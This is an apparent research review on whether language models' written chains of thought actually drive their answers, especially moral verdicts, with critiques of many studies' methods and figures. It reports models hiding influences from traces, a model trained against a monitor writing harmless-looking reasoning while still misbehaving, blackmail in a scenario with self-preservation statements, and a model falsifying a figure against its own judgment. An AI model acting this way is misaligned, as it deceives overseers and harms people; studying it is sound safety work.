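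Results also vary between studies. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged such cues 39% of the time, compared with 74.8% in Young's study. Young's cues were more explicit, and he suggests that the model may have changed and that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment.

A cue test gives little evidence about how a model reasons without a cue. A model might always mention a professor's opinion when the prompt includes one, yet write steps irrelevant to its verdict when the prompt doesn't. A missing mention also doesn't show that the trace had no effect. If the professor's opinion led the model to write more about confidentiality, and those sentences changed the verdict, the opinion would have affected the verdict through the trace, even though the trace never mentioned the professor.

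Zaman and Srivastava ran a similar mediation analysis on questions that require several steps of reasoning and also found that cues could change answers through traces that didn't mention them. In some models, more than half of the traces that had failed the cue test counted as faithful on other tests. Allowing more computation also greatly increased how often models mentioned the cue, up to 90% in some settings. Even so, a person reading a trace that doesn't mention the professor couldn't know that his opinion had shaped it.

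The cases a cue has influenced are also harder to identify for value-laden questions. Suppose 20 of 100 traces on the school-bus question end in "Do not report", and the number rises to 50 after the researcher adds that a professor of medical ethics favours silence. About 20 of those 50 would probably have reached the same verdict anyway. If 30 of the 50 mention the professor, the researcher can't tell whether these are the 30 that the cue changed.

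### Cutting and corrupting the trace

Another approach is to edit the trace and ask for the verdict again. Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this with Claude models in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), cutting traces short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing the reasoning. If the model gives the same answer whatever the trace contains, the answer probably doesn't depend much on the trace. According to Young's summary of their results, this dependence varied substantially between tasks, so a single faithfulness score for a model could be misleading.

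A researcher could cut the school-bus trace after each sentence and sample verdicts at each cut. If the share of "Report" verdicts rose from 60% after the sentence about secrecy to 85% after the sentence about danger, that would be evidence that the sentence about danger mattered. But asking for a verdict halfway through also cuts off other considerations the model might have written before answering.

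Letting the model continue writing after an edit has a different problem. If a researcher deletes the sentence about the children, the model may write another one like it. The verdict would then stay the same even if it depended heavily on the thought of the children, so the test would only measure whether the model needed that particular sentence.

Models can also correct a corrupted trace without mentioning the correction. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which a model miscalculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, in a later step. A model could similarly correct the claim "a seizure at the wheel would endanger nobody" if a researcher inserted it, because the question contains the evidence against it.

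An edit may change the verdict only because it makes the text unnatural. Barez and colleagues point out that a deletion or paraphrase can produce a trace the model would hardly ever write, and the model may respond to it unpredictably. This is another reason to compare the edit with one of similar size elsewhere in the trace.

Testing every sentence of a long trace with many samples takes a lot of computation. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs less computation and estimates how much each part of a trace affects the probability of what comes later. The number of model runs it needs grows only in proportion to the number of parts. Across five datasets and four reasoning models, the method's estimates matched the models' behaviour better than the alternatives tested.

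### Resampling from a step

Instead of altering the text, a researcher can stop at some point in a trace and let the model finish it many times. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step changed the chance that the model would reach the final answer it had originally given:

$$A=P(v^*\mid s,a)-P(v^*\mid s)$$

Here $v^*$ is the original answer, $s$ is the text so far (including the question) and $a$ is the next step. This "self-advantage" compares the model only with itself, so it needs no answer key and works for moral verdicts too. The model writes all of the text, so there are no unnatural edits.

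Du and colleagues sampled 50 continuations at each step of traces on problems from six mathematics benchmarks. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it had changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. For Qwen3-1.7B with its reasoning mode off, only 1.8% of steps met this standard. Almost all traces on the difficult AIME problems contained at least one such step, but a smaller share of traces on easier benchmarks did.

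These steps were often hard to identify from their wording. In one trace on a geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake. The probability of its final answer stayed the same the first time, but rose from about 52% to 94% the second time, when the model found a wrong sign in the position of a point.

The researchers then tested whether language models could identify the consequential steps by reading the trace. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how well it ranked those steps above the others. Because the measurements were noisy, even a perfect reader would have scored only about 0.6.

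The best judge without special training scored one-ninth of that limit. Models trained for the task scored 0.28 to 0.30 on traces with wrong answers, but 0.065 to 0.10 on traces with correct ones. A reader who tries to pick out the decisive sentence in a trace is therefore likely to be wrong, at least in mathematics.

A step with a low self-advantage may still be necessary. In the school-bus example, 90% of traces mention danger. The model recommends reporting in 80% of all traces and in 85% of those that mention danger. The self-advantage of mentioning danger is therefore only 0.05, too small to count as consequential, because the model was very likely to mention it anyway. Yet a trace that mentions danger is 50 percentage points more likely to end in "Report" than one that doesn't.

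Du and colleagues acknowledge this point, using the example of a logical calculation that a capable model always gets right, but it weakens one of their own conclusions. With reasoning mode on, 61% of Qwen3-1.7B's traces were likely to end correctly from the first step, up from 24% with it off. They conclude that the model had effectively solved more of the problems before it began to write. However, they estimated these chances by letting the model finish its reasoning, so a model that needs the reasoning and reliably gets it right would produce the same result.

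### Replacing internal states

Researchers with access to a model's hidden states can change those states while leaving the text of the reasoning unchanged. In *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) ran a model on a question with and without reasoning. They replaced the hidden states at the positions of the reasoning with states from the run without it, and measured how far the log-probability of a fixed reference answer fell ($\Delta_{\text{trace}}$). As a control, they did the same at an equal number of random positions outside the reasoning ($\Delta_{\text{control}}$).

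$$\text{CMI}=\frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{trace}}-\Delta_{\text{control}})}{\Delta_{\text{trace}}+\Delta_{\text{control}}}$$

If the log-probability falls by 0.6 in the test and 0.2 in the control, CoT-mediated influence (CMI) is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The researchers call a value near 0 "causal bypass", meaning that the model reaches its answer without using the reasoning.

In the paper's pilot with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, CMI was 0 for four of the eight questions, including both factual ones. The highest value in the table is 0.564, for a logic problem that the model got wrong, but the text gives a maximum of 0.375.

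Eight questions are too few to support the paper's claim that bypass is the "dominant regime". The formula may also overstate how common bypass is. If the log-probability falls by 0.6 in the test and 0.7 in the control, CMI is 0, even though disrupting the reasoning had a considerable effect. A zero therefore means the reasoning mattered no more than other parts of the prompt, which may include the question itself.

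The reference answers were also very improbable to begin with. Their log-probabilities ranged from about −12 to −25, so even the most probable had a chance of about five in a million. Long answers have low probabilities anyway, but the model may never have been close to writing some of these. For a moral question, it would be better to measure the probabilities of the verdicts the model actually gives.

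### Reasoning after the answer is fixed

Researchers can also compare when an answer becomes readable from a model's hidden states with when it appears in the trace. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* did this for nine models on seven reasoning benchmarks. At each step, the researchers converted the hidden state into probabilities for the next word and treated the model as committed once the correct answer had a probability above 30%. They checked whether the text had already reached that answer by then.

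Suppose a trace has ten steps, and the model commits to an answer internally at step three but first states it in the text at step nine. The hidden state and the text agree at steps one, two, nine and ten, so the agreement is 40%. The average in the study was 61.9%, with large differences between benchmarks. The most common kind of mismatch, at 58.0%, was a step that barely changed the internal probability.

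The researchers tested whether such steps contributed to the answer. Replacing them with other text lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, well within chance, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. Cutting the trace at one of these steps also gave 7.8 points higher accuracy than cutting it at a random step. Much of this text therefore seems to come too late to affect the answer.

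Some evidence also suggests that the internal signal is causal. Removing the part of the hidden state that pointed towards the answer changed whether the model was right in up to 55% of cases. However, that figure comes from a test with only 20 questions and is the strongest result from several settings.

This method tracks the probability of the correct answer, so it needs adjusting for moral questions. A researcher could instead track the probability of the verdict that ends the trace. A threshold of 30% might also be too low for a choice between two verdicts, since an undecided model could give each nearly 50%.

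### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues draw on results like these to argue that a chain of thought alone isn't enough to explain a model's answer. Using GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on the subject, they estimate that 21.7% rely on traces being faithful, either in their methods or in arguments about safety. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did.

Part of their argument is that a language model processes many things in parallel, but a text has to present them one at a time. Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with other calculations. When they asked how it had done this, it described the school method of adding digits and carrying the one. However, the model gave this explanation after answering and had not written out those steps beforehand.

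Networks can also have several routes to the same answer, so deleting a step may have no effect because another route takes over. Barez and colleagues regard this as one reason traces often fail tests of relevance. It also makes those tests harder to interpret, because a model could have used the deleted step and switched routes only after it was removed.

There is evidence that training can make traces less reliable. When developers rewarded a model for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor, the model learned to write harmless-looking text but continued to misbehave.

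The main reply is that a trace can serve as working memory. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive operations it can perform before producing a token. For a longer calculation, it can write down intermediate results and use them later. If a task is hard enough to require this, the trace is part of the computation and probably contains information about it. A monitor could then detect a complicated harmful plan even if the trace left out many other things.

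Barez and colleagues accept much of this reply. They agree that traces are useful for monitoring, and they want researchers to assess faithfulness task by task. But they still worry that a model may rely on its written reasoning to reach an answer in one context and not in another, and that a reader can't tell which from the text alone.

Two findings complicate the working-memory argument. First, some models do better on certain tasks when they can produce meaningless filler, such as dots, before answering, particularly if they have been trained to use it. A trace can therefore help through the extra computation it allows, even if the meaning of its words contributes little.

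Second, *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* found that the timing of the trace tended to match the internal answer less well where reasoning improved accuracy more (a correlation of −0.42). The correlation is moderate and depends heavily on one planning benchmark. It also concerns when the answer appears, so earlier parts of the trace could still have been essential to reaching it.

Some people object that faithfulness is too strict a standard because humans also invent reasons for what they do. Barez and colleagues answer that people in important jobs can be cross-examined using other evidence, such as official documents, and that researchers can inspect a model's internal activity in ways that would be unacceptable with a person's thoughts. Their answer is a good reason to test traces more carefully, but it doesn't imply that an explanation must meet all four of their criteria to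 be useful.

### Where short moral questions fall

The school-bus question requires a model to weigh a few facts and two or three considerations, with no long calculation, so it could plausibly reach a verdict without writing anything. The simplest check is to sample verdicts with reasoning turned off. If 99% are "Report" both with and without a trace, the reasoning can have little effect on the overall result.

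Evidence from other subjects is consistent with this, including Du and colleagues' results on easier benchmarks and the early internal answers reported in *Reasoning Theater*. But "easy" means something different for a moral question, because a dilemma can be simple to process and still finely balanced. If a model is undecided between reporting and staying silent, one sentence about the children may be enough to decide its verdict.

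A short moral trace can affect the verdict even when the model doesn't need it as working memory, but the trace may still omit other influences. One reason to trust traces on hard problems is that the model has to write down its intermediate results to succeed. It doesn't have to do this on the school-bus question, so a word in the prompt could influence the verdict without leaving any sign in the trace.

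A model may depend more on its trace in longer moral problems. If a hospital has to divide scarce treatments among 30 patients according to several rules, a model will probably need to write down who qualifies under each rule before it can decide. The trace would then contain work that the decision depends on, though the choice between the rules could still have causes that don't appear in the trace.

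Most of the experiments in this section used mathematics, logic or factual questions, where "hard" means that models often get the answer wrong. One exception is a test by Du and colleagues on 100 everyday moral conflicts, in which 58% of Qwen3-1.7B's traces contained at least one consequential step. This is evidence that moral reasoning can affect the verdict, but a step can count as consequential simply by stating the verdict.

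## What the tests show for moral judgments

Researchers have run only a few such tests on value-laden questions. The results give decent evidence that written reasoning can affect a moral verdict, but much less evidence for the last premise behind the school-bus record, that the reasoning does so through the considerations it cites.

### Turning reasoning on and off

The simplest test is to ask a model the same questions with reasoning on and off. Madur did this with five models on 100 scenarios, taking the majority verdict of three answers in each mode. Of the 3,000 calls, 2,963 gave usable answers. The prompt asked for the verdict first and then two or three sentences of reasons, so with reasoning off, a model had to commit to a verdict before giving any reasons. With reasoning on, it wrote a trace before the verdict.

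| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdict changed | Named framework changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since verdicts and framework labels also varied between runs in the same mode. Comparing two batches of answers with reasoning off would show how many majority verdicts change by chance. The low rates for Claude and Gemini are also hard to interpret, because Claude wrote very little and Gemini's "instant" setting still allows some reasoning.

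Reasoning may matter more on disputed questions. Without it, all five models agreed on 79 scenarios and at least one disagreed on the other 21. On those 21, an average of 5.4 of the ten pairs of models agreed, rising to 6.7 with reasoning on. Madur treats this as suggestive, because the result (p = 0.026) would not be statistically significant after correcting for the roughly 20 comparisons in the study. Some of the disagreement would also disappear on a second try even if reasoning had no effect, because he selected these scenarios for the models' disagreement. The models already all agreed on the other 79, so agreement there could only fall, and it did on four.

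Madur also reports that reasoning made three models more consistent when a detail such as a person's nationality or religion changed. Ten scenarios tested this, each in three versions. With reasoning, the number of scenarios with differing verdicts fell from three to one for DeepSeek and from two to one for both GPT-5.5 and Qwen. This is encouraging, but it is a net change of four scenarios across three models.

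### Shifts in survey answers

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, measured how reasoning affects survey answers rather than verdicts. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten basic human values in a circle so that neighbouring values tend to go together and opposite ones tend to conflict.

| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Self-enhancement | Power, achievement |
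| Openness to change | Stimulation, self-direction |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism (concern for all people and nature), benevolence (concern for people close to oneself) |
| Conservation | Tradition, conformity, security |

The tenth value, hedonism, lies between self-enhancement and openness to change.

Zhang and colleagues gave 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, each in 625 contexts. They converted the probability of each possible answer into scores for the ten values. When models reasoned before answering, hedonism rose by 0.056 and achievement by 0.047 on average, while power fell by 0.014. They conclude that reasoning pushes models towards conservation and self-enhancement. The lower power score doesn't fit this conclusion well, since power is one of the two main self-enhancement values.

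The shifts are also small. For comparison, a targeted prompt moved one Qwen model's power score from 0.44 to 0.85. On a second dataset, about safety, reasoning moved 16 of 20 scores by less than 0.1, while changing the prompt moved all 20 by at least 0.19.

The study uses GPT-3.5-Turbo, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama2-13B-Chat to illustrate the effect of reasoning. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 2 date from 2023, and none of the four is a reasoning model, so the results may not apply to current reasoning models.

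One of the reported figures is wrong. The researchers measured how strongly contexts such as economic pressure or social hierarchy moved the scores. This overall sensitivity fell from 1.58 without reasoning to 1.39 with it, which they call an 8% drop. The correct figure is

$$\frac{1.58-1.39}{1.58}\approx 12\%$$

Their own model of the effect multiplies sensitivity by 0.88, which also implies a 12% drop. Sensitivity to contexts involving risk, however, rose by 13%.

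A higher hedonism score is also weak evidence about the content of the reasoning, because the score comes from the survey answers and can rise even if no trace mentions pleasure.

### Why a changed verdict is not enough

Suppose that turning reasoning on raises the share of "Report" verdicts in the school-bus case from 60% to 80%, and that the model mentions danger in 90% of its traces. If the researcher has enough samples to rule out chance, the reasoning has had an effect. But in the traces the model also restates the question, mentions confidentiality and considers alternatives, and writing them gives it more computation before it answers. Any of these could have produced the change. The correlations that Samway and colleagues found between rationales and choices can't show which one did, nor can the probes that Huang and colleagues used to detect ethical frameworks.

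A better comparison gives the model something else to write. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used this comparison to study whether models act on their own moral judgments. In one of the 248 main scenarios, Dana works in a hospital office and has to record the average emergency-room wait, which is 38 minutes. An average below 30 minutes would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers. The model judged in one call which option was right for Dana. In separate calls, it acted as Dana and replied with only a letter.

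In one scenario, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct judged that entering the honest figure was right, but entered a false one, 29 minutes, in 20 of 32 attempts. It acted against its own judgment in about one in five of the scenarios that passed the study's screening. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a similar gap between judgment and action, but the test detected no such gap in three other models.

Reblitz-Richardson then had the two models that showed a gap reason about the stakes before acting, and compared this with a non-moral task of the same length. The models violated the norm less often after reasoning about the stakes than after the non-moral task. Extra computation can't explain the difference, so the subject of the reasoning must matter.

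Further scenarios tested why reasoning changed the models' choices. In these, following a written approval rule would harm someone who wasn't present. Reasoning moved OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS-20B towards following the rule, whereas it should have moved them towards breaking it if it worked by making models more concerned for the people affected. Llama moved towards contacting the person who could give approval, but the effect was only about a seventh as large as in the main scenarios.

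Reblitz-Richardson concludes that deliberation moves the action towards the stated rule, whether or not the rule protects anyone. The study used fairly small models and compared two sets of scenarios that may differ in other ways. But the result is a useful warning for anyone reading traces, because a model could write at length about possible victims, and the main effect could be to make it follow a rule.

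### Giving models an expert's reasoning

*MoReBench* contains two kinds of evidence about whether moral reasoning affects the verdict. One comes from its 23,018 expert-written criteria, an average of 23 for each of the 1,000 dilemmas. The researchers used these criteria to score the reasoning traces and final responses of 14 models on half of the dilemmas, and tested whether models with better traces also gave better responses.

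Longer texts tend to satisfy more criteria, so the researchers also calculated a score corrected for length:

$$s_{LC}=s\times\frac{1000}{\text{average length in characters}}$$

The scores for traces and responses had a correlation of 0.472 (p = 0.08) with this correction and 0.21 (p = 0.47) without it. *MoReBench* interprets the higher figure as evidence that chains of thought are "moderately faithful" in moral evaluation.

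This correlation is weak evidence, and it isn't statistically significant. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote both short traces and short responses, which gave them high corrected scores on both. Without these two models, the correlation recalculated from the published scores is about 0.09. Even a strong correlation wouldn't measure faithfulness, because a capable model could write a good trace and a good response without either depending on the other.

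All 14 models had higher uncorrected scores for their responses than for their traces, with averages of 72.3 and 55.0. Commercial models' traces are often only summaries, but DeepSeek-V3.1, whose full traces were available, also scored 73.9 for its responses and 53.0 for its traces. Its responses therefore often included points missing from its traces.

The other evidence comes from an intervention that reused the experts' opposing arguments on 30 dilemmas, each around 500 words long. The researchers tested models under three conditions:

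- **Thinking for Oneself:** the model reasons as usual and chooses an action.
- **Echo Chamber:** an expert's argument for that same action replaces the model's reasoning.
- **Devil's Advocate:** an expert's argument for the other action replaces the model's reasoning.

The table shows how often the choice differed from the one the model made with its own reasoning. The figures are averages over five trials, with standard deviations in brackets.

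| Model | Changed with an argument for its choice | Changed with an argument against its choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | 2.0% (2.7) | 80.7% (3.9) |
| GPT-5-mini-high | 1.3% (1.6) | 84.0% (3.9) |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 9.6% (2.5) | 92.3% (2.5) |

The paper's text describes all three models as open-weight and names a Qwen model, but its table lists GPT-5-mini instead. This matters because outsiders can't normally replace the hidden reasoning of a commercial model like GPT-5-mini. The text also gives 9.3% as the highest rate of change with a supporting argument, while the table has 9.6%.

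The researchers conclude that chain of thought is "likely faithful in moral reasoning settings". Their results do rule out the possibility that these models ignore the contents of the reasoning section. They also show that some text could change most of the initial choices.

But a model may follow a supplied argument even if its own reasoning had no influence on its original verdict. Suppose a model's trace about the bus driver only justifies a verdict that was already fixed. If a researcher replaces that trace with 500 words in favour of confidentiality, the model may well switch to "Do not report". The experiment measures how the model responds to an opposing argument, while faithfulness depends on whether the model's own text influenced its verdict.

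The model may also have copied the expert's conclusion without using the argument. A researcher could test this by giving the model only the conclusion, or the argument without its conclusion. Huang and colleagues found that models often change their moral judgments after a short persuasive message, so the high rates may partly reflect how easily models are persuaded.

A test with the model's own traces would be more informative. A researcher could pick a dilemma on which the model's verdict varies, take a trace that led to each verdict, delete the sentences stating a preference, and have the model answer after each edited trace. If each trace still led to its original verdict, the model's reasoning would be at least part of why its verdict varies.

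### Principled language and chosen actions

Kasat and colleagues classified the reasons in each response by Kohlberg's stages and compared them with the chosen action. The example reasons in the table below are invented, and the last two columns give the shares that Kasat and colleagues report.

| Stage | A reason for reporting the bus driver | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Avoiding punishment | The doctor will be in trouble if the bus crashes. | about 5% | 0% |
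| 2. Self-interest | Reporting is better for her career. | about 10% | 1% |
| 3. Social expectations | People expect a good doctor to protect children. | about 15% | 3% |
| 4. Law and order | The law requires doctors to report unsafe drivers. | about 50% | 10% |
| 5. Rights and social agreements | Patients and the public would accept an exception for grave danger. | about 15% | 55% |
| 6. Universal principles | Every life has equal worth, whatever the law requires. | about 5% | 31% |

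The 13 models answered six classic dilemmas under three prompts: to respond directly, to reason step by step, and to respond as a moral philosopher. The average stages were 5.20, 5.48 and 5.61, respectively, and the differences were not statistically significant.

Kasat and colleagues call the models' consistency across dilemmas "near-robotic" and report that every model had an intraclass correlation above 0.90, where 1 means perfect consistency. But the caption of one of their charts contradicts this by describing DeepSeek-V3.1's figure as notably low. It is also unclear how they calculated a figure for each model, because the method they describe treats the models as subjects and the dilemmas as raters, which gives one figure for the whole group.

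To measure agreement between reasons and actions, they used Cramér's V:

$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\,(k-1)}}$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures how far the counts differ from those expected if reasons and actions were unrelated, $n$ is the number of responses, and $k$ is the smaller of the number of stages and the number of actions. A value of 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one. The result was 0.61, which they interpret as broad agreement between reasoning and action in most models.

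But differences between the dilemmas could produce this association by themselves. For example, nearly all responses to the trolley problem broke a rule, while nearly all responses to a dilemma about a doctor telling the truth followed one. Suppose each of these dilemmas has 50 responses. In the trolley case, 40 are at Stage 6, 10 are at Stage 5, and all break the rule. In the doctor case, 10 are at Stage 6, 40 are at Stage 5, and all follow the rule. Stage is unrelated to action within each dilemma, yet pooling the responses gives a V of 0.6.

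#### Is it moral ventriloquism?

Kasat and colleagues suggest that training teaches models to produce the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself, which they call "moral ventriloquism". Their evidence is that models of every size tested almost always use principled language, and that models sometimes combine it with actions that seem to fit a lower stage of moral reasoning.

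The same data have other explanations. A model may apply the same principles consistently, as a committed Kantian would, and therefore reach Stage 6 on every dilemma. Or it may have learned standard answers from textbooks. Kohlberg made the dilemma about Heinz and the stolen drug famous, and Madur notes that classic cases like this are almost certainly in models' training data. Repeating those answers would also be a kind of imitation, but it needn't come from training models to sound ethical.

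The measurements could also create part of the pattern. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that Kohlberg's highest stages resemble what developers reward in training, and that LLM judges may respond to the same language. Their human baseline relies partly on the Moral Machine, which recorded people's choices but not the reasons that define the stages. The Stage 4 figures also conflict. The reported overall share is 10%, but a chart by model shows Stage 4 responses from only two of the 13 models, at about 11% each, which would make the overall share less than 2%.

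They cite Qwen3-30B Coder as evidence that training is responsible, because they say it received less training on moral language and had lower stage scores. But it averaged 5.33, higher than six other models, including the general-purpose Qwen3-32B at 5.00.

The researchers didn't edit the models' reasoning in this study, so their experiment can't show whether principled arguments affected the choices. They likewise call ventriloquism a hypothesis that would need evidence from inside the models. They also propose testing models on dilemmas where the most principled-sounding response conflicts with the correct action. This could expose empty rhetoric, but only if people agreed on which action was correct.

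### Removing one kind of reason

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest existing test of a single kind of reason. It studies four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where a model can blackmail an employee by threatening to expose his affair. Some traces include statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which could be read as evidence that the model resorts to blackmail to protect itself.

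For each model, the researchers took 20 traces that had ended in blackmail and resampled from each sentence 100 times. Models often repeat a deleted idea later on, so the researchers kept resampling until it stayed out of the rest of the trace. They then compared the outcomes with those of traces that kept the sentence:

$$D_{KL}\big[P(\text{outcome}\mid\text{idea absent})\,\|\,P(\text{outcome}\mid\text{sentence present})\big]$$

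Statements about self-preservation had a measured effect of only about 0.001 to 0.003. If there were two possible outcomes and 80% of traces ended in blackmail, a value of 0.003 would correspond to a change of about three percentage points. These statements were also the easiest to remove, disappearing for good after one to four rounds. Sentences that laid out a plan for blackmail had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues conclude that the self-preservation statements work more like rationalisations than causes.

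In this result, a reason that readers would find convincing has little effect on the decision. But the test may not isolate the effect of the reason's content. The replacement sentences could differ from the originals in length and tone, and the rest of the trace could change too. Keeping only continuations in which the idea never returns may also select traces that differ in other ways. The model could also be acting to protect itself because of something in the prompt, without writing that reason down.

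Macar and colleagues also tried to prevent blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or similar thoughts. Sentences written by hand or taken from other traces had little effect, but those the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. An unnatural edit can therefore make a kind of reason look irrelevant when it isn't. However, a sentence the model writes to express doubt may also introduce a new plan that could be what changes the outcome.

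In a study of hiring, researchers had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for an IT job. To estimate the effects of many different reasons, they grouped similar sentences from the model's traces and measured how the chance of a "yes" changed after each kind. Sentences that called the candidate overqualified were among the most common of those that strongly lowered that chance. This links a specific consideration to a decision, though some of these sentences may have come close to stating a rejection.

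*MM-SCALE* (2026) tests whether models' moral ratings depend on the evidence their rationales cite. Models rated the morality of actions using a picture and a written description, and explained their ratings. Researchers then replaced the picture with a grey patch or the description with a generic placeholder, and checked whether the rating changed by at least one point. Ratings changed much less often when the rationale was based on the picture than when it was based on the description. A rationale can therefore describe a picture in detail even when the rating hardly depends on the picture. *MM-SCALE* does not treat this result as definitive, because the replacements are unusual inputs. The test also leaves the rationale unchanged, so it can't show what effect the rationale itself has.

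### Replacing a single rationale

To test whether a cited rationale affects the verdict through its content, a researcher would replace only the reasoning step that states it, keep the length and tone the same, and compare the verdicts. No published study appears to have done this for a moral question.

In the school-bus case, the researcher could start with traces that mention danger and delete any sentence that states a verdict. They would then write several versions of the danger sentence:

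| Version | Example | "Report" verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | But a seizure at the wheel could kill the children on the bus. | 85% |
| Same reason, new words | But if she has a seizure while driving, the children could all die. | 84% |
| Another reason to report | But keeping quiet about this could cost the doctor her licence to practise. | 80% |
| Irrelevant but urgent | But a flood in the night could wreck the files in the office. | 62% |

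The percentages are invented. The 22-point difference between the reworded sentence and the irrelevant one would show that the meaning of the sentence matters. But the reworded sentence leads to "Report" only four points more often than the sentence about the doctor's licence. This would suggest that the verdict depends on having some reason to report, and that danger to the children is only slightly more effective than the licence as a reason. Danger could still have played a part in the original verdict, since either reason could be enough by itself.

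Replacement sentences are hard to choose. A model would rarely write about a flood in the middle of this case, and Macar and colleagues' results suggest that it may ignore such a sentence. The researcher could instead sample many sentences from the model at that point and pick ones that don't mention danger but are about as long and as urgent as the original. Readers who don't know the purpose of the test could check whether the length and urgency match. Using several replacements of each kind would reduce the influence of any one sentence.

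The researcher should leave the other sentences in the edited trace unchanged and ask for a verdict directly after it. Letting the model continue reasoning in a separate run would show whether it restores the missing reason.

In this experiment, about 63 verdicts per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 84% and 62%, but detecting the difference between 84% and 80% would take about 1,450. The researcher would also need traces from many dilemmas to draw a general conclusion about how the model treats danger.

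Even then, the question would mention the school bus in every version, so the danger to the children could affect the verdict directly. Repeating the test with the delivery-van question would help separate this direct effect from the effect of the sentence in the trace.
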